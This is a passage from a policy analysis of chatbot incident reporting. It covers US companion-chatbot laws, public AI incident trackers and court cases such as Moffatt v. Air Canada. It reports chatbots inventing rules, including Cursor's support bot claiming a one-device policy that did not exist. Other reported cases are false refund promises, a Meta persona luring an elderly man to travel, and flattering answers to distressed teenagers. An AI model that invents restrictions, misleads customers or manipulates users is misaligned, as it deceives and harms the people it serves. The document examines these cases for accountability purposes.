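The Virginia Senate passed the bill on 17 February 2026 with 36 votes in favour (FastDemocracy, *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act*, 2026). On 2 March, a House of Delegates committee postponed it to the next session by a voice vote, so it has not become law (Virginia House of Delegates, *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda*, 2026).

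### A channel for complaints

California legislated on the subject again in 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager. The law's authors write in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children* that he died in 2025 after "coaching by ChatGPT".

The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the version of the bill that the committee considered in June, under which anyone could report an incident to the operator and consumers could complain to the attorney general. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, keeps both channels. Operators that allow children on their platforms need a reporting channel from 1 July 2027, and the attorney general must open the consumer complaint channel by 1 January 2028.

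The legislature removed provisions that would have made more information public. The June version would have let people read summaries of other reports to the same operator, and it would have required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on trends in the bill's mandatory safety audits. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) had warned of major annual costs for that report. Under the final law, the attorney general must collect complaints but has no duty to publish anything about them.

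Both channels accept much less serious events than Virginia's bill would have. The operator's channel is for incidents regarding a "child safety risk", defined as a reasonably foreseeable risk of harm, so near misses qualify. The harms include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The statute sets no threshold for the attorney general's channel, which also takes complaints involving adults. For example, a widower could complain that a companion app had pressed him into buying it expensive virtual gifts.

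But people can't file a complaint unless they know something went wrong, and the boy's parents may never have heard of the app. Adam's Law helps them a little. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed himself because of his conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The operator has the transcripts but does not have to tell the state, so the attorney general will learn of the case only if the parents think to file a complaint in the weeks after their son's injury.

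### Who is left out

The laws in California, Colorado and Georgia and the bill in Virginia all exempt customer service bots, but they word the exemption differently.

| Law or bill | Which customer service bots are exempt |
|---|---|
| California (SB 243 and Adam's Law) | Bots used only for customer service |
| Colorado (House version of April 2026) | Services designed primarily for shopping, returns, customer support and similar tasks |
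| Georgia (SB 540) | Customer service bots that either do not sustain a relationship or are not designed to elicit emotional attachment |
| Virginia (SB 796, not enacted) | Bots that a business uses solely for customer service or for information about its products |

The pharmacy's opening-hours bot would be exempt under all of these wordings, even if its advice to double a dose put a customer in hospital. Colorado's April version also exempts bots limited to a narrow topic, but only if they cannot hold a conversation about suicide or produce sexual content. A pharmacy bot that runs on a general language model might fail that test, but it would still be exempt as a customer service bot.

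The wording matters more for a borderline bot. Suppose a cosmetics shop gives its assistant a name and a memory, and the assistant asks returning customers how their week went. In California, the assistant might lose its exemption if it consoled a customer about her divorce, because it would no longer be used only for customer service. It would stay exempt in Georgia unless the shop had designed it to elicit emotional attachment, and in Colorado as long as its main purpose was selling cosmetics.

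Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than on what its maker designed it for, and they expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companion apps. A model developer's own assistant may therefore fall under the California laws while a shop's assistant built on the same model does not.

Exempting customer service bots makes sense in a law about emotional attachment but is harder to justify for incident reporting, because wrong advice about medication or bleach can injure someone who feels no attachment to the bot. A customer in distress may also tell a shop's bot that he wants to die, and SB 243 does not require the shop to refer him to a hotline or to count the conversation.

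Of the four kinds of failure, an American shop is most likely to have to report a data leak. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain types of personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Whether a name and an address are enough to require notice depends on the state.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not fill the gap, because they address catastrophic risks and target large developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. According to Merken and Scarcella, the California law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to disclose how they assess dangers such as loss of human control or help with bioweapons. A shop or a small chatbot vendor is not a large frontier developer. Even if the company behind the model is, an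 incident that puts a single customer in hospital falls far below SB 53's threshold for deaths and injuries.

### The dispute over Adam's Law

Trade associations opposed Adam's Law unless the legislature amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarises their objections. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the audits burdensome and ineffective. It also argued that companies could hardly apply a standard of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", since children differ so much in development and resilience. It said that having to publish internal risk analyses would make companies less candid and invite lawsuits. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that yearly risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

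TechNet, another trade group, objected that California was adding a law before it knew whether SB 243 worked, since the first reports under SB 243 were not due until July 2027. TechNet was right that there was no record to judge by, but waiting for the reports would not have shown much about whether the law worked. They will count the notices operators showed and include almost nothing about whether the notices helped. In Georgia, the CCIA's *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026) asked the governor to reject the bill, arguing that one state's rules for digital services can affect companies nationwide.

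Child-safety groups thought the risk of doing too little was greater. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy told the Assembly committee that the known tragedies were not isolated, and that a chatbot built to please may agree with a teenager who says he is worthless. It wanted incident reporting, audits and a right to sue in the same law. Children Now and Encode asked for a stronger bill, and Oakland Privacy wanted the bill to protect users of every age.

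The attorneys general of 42 states had already asked major AI developers for steps that Adam's Law does not require. According to the committee's analysis, the requests in their letter about flattering and delusional chatbot answers included a public log of incidents and corrective measures, published statistics on complaints, and prompt notice to users who had received potentially harmful answers.

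The final law gives startups much of what they wanted on audits. Audits are required every two years starting in 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. The complaint channel requirement has no such exemption, so even a tiny companion app must have a channel if it admits children.

The objections in the committee's analysis concern audits, risk assessments, vague standards and lawsuits, not the complaint channels. This fits the costs. An audit means paying outside experts, whereas a complaint channel needs little more than an inbox and someone to read it. A report like the one in Virginia's bill would take a few paragraphs and would be required only after someone had been seriously hurt. The expensive part is monitoring conversations for signs of a crisis, and SB 243 already requires companion chatbot operators of every size to respond to those signs.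 Requiring them to report the serious cases they learn about would add very little cost.

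## How public incident trackers decide what to include

Public incident trackers have no risk classes and no minimum number of users, so they can record chatbot failures that neither the AI Act nor the American state laws require anyone to report. The case of the pharmacy customer who doubled her dose and spent two nights in hospital would probably qualify for all the main trackers, as long as somebody published an account of it.

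### Four trackers and their rules

Human editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. It began as a spreadsheet in 2018, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now maintains it. The database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) says the founders rejected the words "accident" and "malfunction" because they leave out intended harm, and "hazard" and "vulnerability" because they don't describe events.

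The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news reports automatically, and an AI system writes a summary of each event and explains how it fits the OECD's definitions. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a wider scope that includes job losses and misleading marketing. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify each incident and score the severity of the harm in ten categories.

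| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition of an incident** | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Actual harm to which an AI system led, directly or indirectly | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | As in the AI Incident Database |
| **Near misses** | Incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Hazards | Incidents, because potential harm is enough | As in the AI Incident Database |
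| **Source of reports** | Submissions that cite published sources | News sites | Media, research and legal reports, plus submissions | The AI Incident Database |
| **Checking** | Human editors | AI-written label and explanation | Human curators | Language model classifies the editors' records |
| **Repeats** | "Variants" under the first incident | One page for all articles about an event | One entry per case, with links to reports | As in the AI Incident Database |

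AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, fits sudden chatbot failures, such as dangerous advice about bleach, better than gradual ones, such as a user's growing dependence on a companion app over a year. The repository may record gradual problems as "issues", a separate type of entry. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues there in September 2024.

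### When a wrong answer counts

The AI Incident Database has the most detailed published rules of the four. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask about a possible incident:

- Did a specific event happen, rather than a general risk or trend?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
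- Did the system help to cause the harm, so that the event would probably have gone differently without it?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editors record published allegations and do not judge whether they are true. They prefer sources such as court filings and regulators' notices, but accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. The pharmacy customer's daughter could therefore get the case into the database without a journalist's help.

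Atherton and McGregor add that a chatbot's false or offensive reply is not automatically an incident. Editors should look for signs such as a user relying on the answer, the disclosure of private information, psychological injury or repeated harmful interaction. Bad advice or a promise of a refund that doesn't exist therefore usually counts only once a customer has acted on it. A leak can count as soon as the bot shows one customer another's address. But if a shop's chat transcripts become public through an unprotected server, the case is outside the database's scope because the AI did not cause the exposure.

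An event counts as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, so the case of the customer who read the warning on the bleach bottle in time would qualify. If a safety filter had blocked the chatbot's answer before she saw it, the event would usually not count, because the safeguard worked as designed. A wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue" or a product error.

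The OECD monitor classed a health authority's warning about poisoning as a hazard because injury or death was plausible but there was no sign of harm yet.

The OECD's monitor can set a low bar when harm has already occurred. *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) covers a delivery firm's bot that wrote negative poems about the firm and swore at a customer who was testing its limits. The page cites harm to the firm's reputation. An editor at the AI Incident Database could also include the case, since its rules count reputational harm too, but the swearing alone would not be enough.

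The trackers also differ in how firmly they state what happened. A Meta chatbot persona posing as a real woman persuaded a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man to travel to meet her, and he had a fatal fall on the way. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) calls his death "a direct consequence" of the system's outputs. The AI Incident Database uses "reportedly" in its title and describes the conversation as "linked to" his fall. A notice on the OECD page says the monitor's content does not represent the organisation's official views, so the stronger wording is not an OECD finding.

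### How the trackers classify harm and causes

In *Adding structure to AI Harm*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, presents a framework for describing harm. The framework separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, and CSET expects users to adapt it to their own data. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the four elements that an AI harm must have under the CSET taxonomy: someone or something that suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The OECD's definition also accepts an indirect link.

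CSET also distinguishes tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm involves observable injury, loss or damage, such as the pharmacy customer's hospital stay or a fee someone paid because of a chatbot's false promise. A leaked address or a manipulative conversation would more often cause intangible harm, at least until something observable follows. Anyone who counted only tangible harm would therefore miss many leaks and manipulative conversations.

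The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. Annotators record what the system was supposed to do, which technology it used and why it failed, and mark each entry as "known" or "potential". The reason for a chatbot's failure will often remain "potential", because an annotator can rarely tell from a news story whether a shop's bot invented a refund rule or repeated an outdated document the shop had uploaded.

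The two MIT taxonomies come from a repository of AI risks. The causal taxonomy classifies problems by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, including misinformation, privacy and human-computer interaction. The pharmacy bot's error would probably be classified as AI-caused, unintentional, post-deployment and misinformation, and those codes would be the same if the bot had given the wrong closing time.

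The OECD's 29 reporting criteria combine several of these questions in one form. Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added 19 to cover important details the ten left out.

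The seven mandatory fields are the title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisations behind it are optional, so a complete report could leave out which chatbot failed and when. A vendor looking for other affected shops would need those details, though a policymaker studying types of harm may not.

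The more detailed schemes also take more work to fill in. The CSET taxonomy for the AI Incident Database has 70 criteria, and GMF has 18. Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy covers the whole database. Krawczyk and colleagues report that most entries contain only basic fields such as the title, date and deployer.

### How two trackers coded the Air Canada case

Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 639*, and the OECD lists it as *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024).

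| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 11 November 2022 | 15 February 2024 |
| **Problem or harm** | False or misleading information | Economic or property harm; reputational harm |
| **Cause** | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Malfunction or erroneous output |
| **Who suffered the harm** | The passenger, by name | Consumers |
| **Setting** | The airline's website chatbot | Travel, leisure and hospitality; customer service |

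The two sets of codes complement each other, but neither shows what was unusual about the case, which is that a business's own bot promised a discount the business then refused to give. "False or misleading information" would also apply to a chatbot that gave the wrong height for a mountain, and "economic harm" would also apply to a stolen credit card. A researcher looking for unauthorised commitments would have to read the descriptions.

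The codes also omit the technical cause, because the AI Incident Database applied only the MIT taxonomies to this entry, and the classification was automated. The description mentions the $812.02 in damages and fees that the airline had to pay, but no category covers it. Neither entry records how many other passengers received the same answer.

Even the basic fields can mislead. One tracker lists this case under 2022 and the other under 2024, so a count of chatbot incidents by year depends on which tracker is used. The AI Incident Database also lists the chatbot, alongside Air Canada, as a developer and deployer of the system. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to list products separately from the organisations responsible for them, so this entry probably follows an older practice. The listing is awkward because the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

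### One incident or 500

Suppose an internet provider's chatbot tells 500 customers over one summer that they can cancel without a fee within 30 days, although the contract allows only 14. Of these, 420 don't act on the answer. Another 60 are about to cancel too late when a call centre employee warns them. The remaining 20 cancel late and each pay a €50 fee.

In this example, one fault led to 500 wrong answers, 60 near misses and financial losses for 20 people. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) addressed this kind of repetition with the "variant", a separate event that involves the same AI system and has similar causes and harms. The AI Incident Database groups variants under the first reported incident and does not require a published report for each one.

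The number of incidents recorded would depend on how the news came out. If a newspaper described the whole summer as one episode, the editors would probably create one incident. If customers came forward separately, the editors could create one incident with many variants, or several incidents if they thought grouping would hide important differences. If a consumer group published only the total of 500 wrong answers, without any identifiable cases, the editors would record an issue rather than an incident.

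McGregor and colleagues explain that, two years after the public launch, a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue because the definition of an incident required an actual event. The editors still apply that rule even when there are many reports. Atherton and McGregor note that thousands of reports of an outage do not make it an incident if nobody suffered consequential harm.

The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to be one incident, so a single entry could cover the provider's whole summer. That suits the vendor best, because it has one fault to fix. A regulator would care more about the 20 customers and the €1,000 they lost, and someone comparing providers would also need to know how many customers asked about cancelling. One entry could serve all of them if it gave how many people received the answer, how many acted on it and how many lost money. The OECD's form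 has optional fields for the number of people affected and the breadth of deployment, but none for the number of conversations.

By March 2026, the AI Incident Database had processed 5,499 news reports describing only 1,366 incidents, or about four reports for each, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. A count of reports therefore measures press attention as much as harm. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare the safety of products without a measure of exposure.

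### What a study of children had to add

General categories can hide important differences between the people harmed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system plausibly harmed a child or posed a credible risk of doing so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The incidents involved many kinds of AI, including chatbots, image generators and school security systems.

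The researchers took their broad categories, such as psychological harm, from taxonomies written mainly with adults in mind. These categories mostly worked, but the researchers had to add specific types of harm: sexualisation, sexual exploitation, addiction or compulsive use, and over-reliance or dependency. Sexualisation was the most common type of individual harm, with 316 incidents. Another 131 incidents involved sexual exploitation, and 79 involved addiction or compulsive use.

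They also gave each incident separate codes for harm to the child and harm to a wider group. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of girls they went to school with, who had never used the app themselves. A form designed only for harm to users would not fit these girls. An ordinary chatbot could also harm a child who had never used it, by disclosing something a parent had typed about them.

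For chatbots, the study's findings about causes may matter more. Over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design was the main failure in 146 incidents, and false or invented information was the main failure in 47. A reporting form with space only for the chatbot's "wrong answer" would therefore suit many of these cases badly. As Jiao and colleagues point out, a child can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over weeks without any single reply breaking the rules.

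A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The researchers coded the harm to him as loss of life, under physical and health harms, and recorded the relationship's role under the cause. Because of how they labeled the harm, a search for psychological harm to individual children would miss this case.

The categories were also hard to apply consistently. Before resolving their disagreements, the researchers measured how well they agreed on 150 incidents, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for causes. Firm conclusions usually require a score above 0.80, so they treat their findings about causes as provisional. In 112 incidents, the published accounts had too little detail to classify the harm to the child.

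### What the news leaves out

A chatbot failure reaches a tracker through the news only if the customer connects the harm with the chatbot and tells someone, a journalist finds the story interesting, and the tracker finds the article. The OECD monitor has selected news outlets partly by website traffic, according to Perset and colleagues. An incident in which a Slovenian pharmacy's chatbot put a customer in hospital could be reported in the local paper and still not appear in any tracker.

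Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It is likely to underrepresent harm inside private organisations or during ordinary administration. In their guide, they ask editors to search local outlets and non-English sources where feasible, but editors have limited time.

Unusual stories also attract attention out of proportion to the harm. The AI Incident Database has eight reports about a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, and six about the Air Canada passenger, who lost money. Jiao and colleagues found a similar bias in the incidents involving children, where news reporting covers sudden events that can lead to a lawsuit more than harm that builds up in private. They therefore warn against concluding that sexualisation is more common than emotional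 dependence just because it appears more often in their data.

Companies do little to correct this bias. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that developers and deployers have little incentive to disclose incidents voluntarily, because doing so can expose them to legal and financial risk. People often don't report harm either, partly because they know too little about it. The group designed its taxonomy of AIAAIC's material with non-specialists in mind, but it still has nine categories and 69 subcategories.

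Searching more than one tracker can turn up more incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared incidents with the word "agent" in their titles and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only six in both. The sample is tiny, and the overlap may be different for customer service bots, but the result suggests that a search of one tracker can miss a large share of what the other has recorded. Searching both still misses incidents that never became public.

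Open submissions could bring in some of those cases. Perset and colleagues planned to let people submit incidents to the OECD monitor, partly to make its data more representative. The AI Incident Database already accepts submissions and has a leaderboard to encourage them. Open submissions make the trackers less dependent on journalists, but the records also come to reflect the interests of the people who submit most.

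### Many taxonomies, conflicting definitions

Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because they serve different purposes. They consider conflicting definitions a bigger problem because definitions determine what people are obliged to do.

The Air Canada case mostly supports the first part of this argument. The OECD's codes identify the industry and the type of loss, while MIT's describe the error and whether it was intentional. GMF could add the technical cause. These details are compatible, and a single compulsory taxonomy would have discarded some of them. But extra taxonomies help only if one of them has the missing category and someone fills it in. Neither tracker's codes adequately described a promise that the business never authorised.

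The near miss with the bleach is a better test of the second part, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD label it differently. The label doesn't affect whether the shop's owner needs to call the vendor that evening. But it can change the total for a researcher who combines trackers, even if chatbots behave the same as before. It can also determine whether a company with a legal duty to report breaks the law by saying nothing.

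Much of this friction would disappear if reports recorded whether anyone acted on the answer, what harm followed, and what prevented it from being worse, because readers could then apply their own definitions. News reports often lack these facts. In an early round of coding with CSET's taxonomy, the AI Incident Database listed 41 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as unclear. A shop that has the transcript and can phone the customer is much better placed to establish them.

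## Air Canada's chatbot and promises a business did not authorise

Jake Moffatt won a refund from Air Canada using a screenshot of what the airline's chatbot had written 15 months earlier. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. Although Moffatt had asked for only C$880, lawyers still treat the decision as the starting point for disputes over promises that a chatbot makes without its owner's authority.

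### What the tribunal decided

Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's own page on bereavement travel, but according to that page, the airline did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt did not read the page, according to the law firm Lerners.

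Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent in the screenshot, an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

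Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. For this, a customer has to prove five things:

- The business owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. He accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

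The airline had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the full and reduced fares, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been C$20 higher, because the calculation contains two addition errors of C$10 each.

The order covers only Moffatt. The decision does not mention how many other passengers received the same answer, and the tribunal did not need to ask. But the airline had known about the error for a year by then, and only it could have looked for those passengers.

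### Rulings and cases since then

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, went further in May 2026. The regional consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued a cosmetic clinic because its chatbot described the clinic's two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. The clinic said a contractor had built the bot and trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no such claim. It also argued that the bot worked autonomously and that consumers know AI makes mistakes.

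The court rejected all of this. It described the chatbot as a technical tool over which the clinic had enough control. As proof, it cited the clinic's response to the association's warning letter. The clinic had quickly switched the bot off, then added an instruction and a keyword filter to stop the false answers. The judges said the clinic could have added these safeguards before launch, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications. They also thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

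The clinic faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further breach. The judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell consumers. The Canadian ruling was still formally based on negligence, though Rivers found it in only a few sentences. DLA Piper knew of no similar American ruling as of June 2026. A 2025 California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

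The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided differently in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports, and the court dismissed the claim. The lawyer Ivy Liang explains that, under the ruling, an AI system cannot express its provider's intent, so the promise did not bind the company, and a provider is liable for an error only if it was at fault.

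The Chinese and Canadian rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Hangzhou app was a general assistant that offered a user money, though paying users had never been part of its developer's business, whereas Air Canada's bot explained the airline's own fares to someone about to buy a ticket. Rivers compensated Moffatt for a careless statement and, like the Chinese court, did not hold that the bot had made a binding contract.

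Many disputes never reach a court. In 2026, Quinn, a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his used car. It had confused the amount he still owed on his loan with the price the dealership would pay. An employee noticed and withdrew the offer, but the dealership reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) puts the difference at about C$7,000.

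Sometimes the customer causes the error. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount after an hour of persuasion. The business cancelled the order, which was worth thousands of pounds. An agent who only appears to have authority can bind a business, but only if the customer reasonably believes in that authority. That is hard to argue after an hour of haggling with a machine. The court in Hamm left open whether a business is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

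### The login rule that Cursor's bot invented

A chatbot can also state a restriction that the business did not authorise. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, were being logged out when they switched between devices. eWeek reports that when one of them emailed customer support, a chatbot named "Sam" replied that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", although no such rule existed.

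The error became public when the user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, two forums popular with programmers. According to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), the news spread quickly and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company behind Cursor, then acknowledged on Reddit that a "front-line AI support bot" had given an incorrect response. He apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. The posts Goldman quotes do not include the number of people who had received the invented rule.

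Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, was young, but the product had launched in 2023 and already brought in $100 million a year. Cursor's customers were also unusually good at catching this kind of error, because they understood software and read the same forums, and many of them had the same problem in the same week. People who buy descaler online don't share a forum like that, so the same mistake at a small shop could go on for months.

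The false rule was also harder to discover than Air Canada's false promise. A customer who expects a discount will find out that the promise was false when she asks for it, but a customer who is told she has no right to a refund will probably not ask again and may never learn that the answer was wrong. Businesses may therefore hear about false promises but very little about false refusals, even if their chatbots produce both equally often.

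### A €30 error, four hundred times

Reporting thresholds are usually based on the harm to one person or the total harm from one event. When a chatbot makes a promise the business did not authorise, the harm to each customer tends to be small, and nobody knows the total. The AI Act's test for property damage does not cover a lost refund.

In an invented example, a furniture shop refunds its €30 delivery charge if a delivery arrives more than a week late. Its chatbot tells 400 customers with late deliveries that the charge is never refundable. Eight of them, or 2%, check the terms, complain and get their money back.

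| | One customer who complains | The same answer to 400 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per customer | €30 | €30 |
| Total loss | €30 | €12,000 |
| Customers who discover the error | 1 | 8 |
| Refunds paid | €30 | €240 |
| Loss that remains | €0 | €11,760 |

The shop's complaints desk has seen only eight small disputes, all settled, but the shop has also unintentionally kept €11,760 that belongs to its customers. Under a €100,000 threshold, which EU rules use for computer failures at financial firms, the error would not be reportable until it had affected 3,334 customers.

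The result depends mostly on the share of customers who discover the error. If half did, the shop would refund €6,000 and someone would surely notice the pattern. If 2% did, complaints would be a poor guide to how large the problem is. Even a reporting threshold set as a share of users would require someone to search the transcripts first.

Public trackers have the opposite problem, because they can count a case where the customer ends up losing nothing. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) classifies Quinn's offer as an AI incident with economic and psychological harm. According to the AI-written explanation on the page, honouring the offer later did not undo the harm. The furniture shop's 400 customers together lost far more, but no tracker would list their case unless somebody published it.

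### Are refunds enough?

Consumer law already covers most of these failures. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises businesses to have someone regularly review exchanges about refunds and to correct errors quickly. One of its examples is an agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns policy, much the same failure as the furniture shop's. Businesses that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

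Consumer law can also deal with many small losses at once. In April 2026, the CMA ordered two driving schools owned by the AA, a British motoring association, to refund more than £760,000 to customers and pay a £4.2 million fine over misleading prices, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The case did not involve a chatbot, but the CMA could use the same power against a business whose chatbot misleads customers. Travers Smith's *Consumer law* calculates that refunding £20 each to 500,000 customers would cost a business £10 million, which is a strong reason to check what a chatbot tells people.

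Another advantage, shown by the German case, is that the consumer association could act without finding a patient who had lost money, and the false answers stopped soon after its letter. When someone is wrongly refused €30, a refund and a corrected bot are also a better remedy than an incident report that a regulator does not act on.

All of this works only after somebody notices the error. In Australia, the advice service JustAnswer had a chatbot that invited people to join for A$2, then signed them up for an ongoing subscription. Information Age reports that this lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. A court ordered the company to pay A$10 million and refund customers, so consumer law did address a small loss repeated many times. But the practice continued for almost three years, even though the offer was fixed and any official could have seen it by opening the website. A language model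 may give the wrong answer only when a customer phrases the question a certain way, so an official who tests it may miss the error.

When a business settles complaints individually, it is harder to see that a chatbot is repeating a mistake. After the Air Canada decision, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman asked in National Magazine whether the airline would have been better off "merely settling with this guy". It probably would have been. Air Canada had offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, and if he had accepted it, the public might never have heard of the bot's mistake.

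A new Californian rule could have a similar side effect. From January 2027, businesses must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). An employee can then correct a false promise before it does any harm. But if the employee doesn't report the error, the business won't learn that the chatbot may have made the same promise to customers who never asked for a person.

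However, a business can find repeated errors without reporting them. If Air Canada had reported Moffatt's complaint to an authority in February 2023, the authority would have learned about one passenger. The airline would still have had to search its chat records to find others. A report helps if it must state how many customers received the same answer, or if reports from several businesses point to the same vendor. The CMA's guidance asks businesses to monitor and repair their bots, but it does not ask them to look for customers a bot has already misled or to tell the CMA about them.

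Consumer law is therefore enough for a single wrong answer that the customer has discovered and the business has put right. It does much less for the furniture shop's other 392 customers, whose losses remain until someone searches for them. A single complaint is reason enough to start that search, and the case for telling an outsider begins with what it finds.

The Air Canada case meets both the OECD's definition of an AI incident and the AI Incident Database's test, because Moffatt acted on the answer and lost money. It would not have triggered a report under Article 73 of the AI Act or the American chatbot laws. Its inclusion in the trackers assumes that the chatbot used AI, but McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision does not make this clear.

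## Harmful advice, from one helpline's chatbot to millions of conversations

Jake Moffatt could prove a loss because airline tickets have a price. Harm from bad health advice is harder to trace, since someone who follows it may fall ill weeks later and never connect the illness to a chatbot. An early and well-documented case of bad advice involved Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew in May 2023 because it had given dieting advice.

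### The scripted version and its trial

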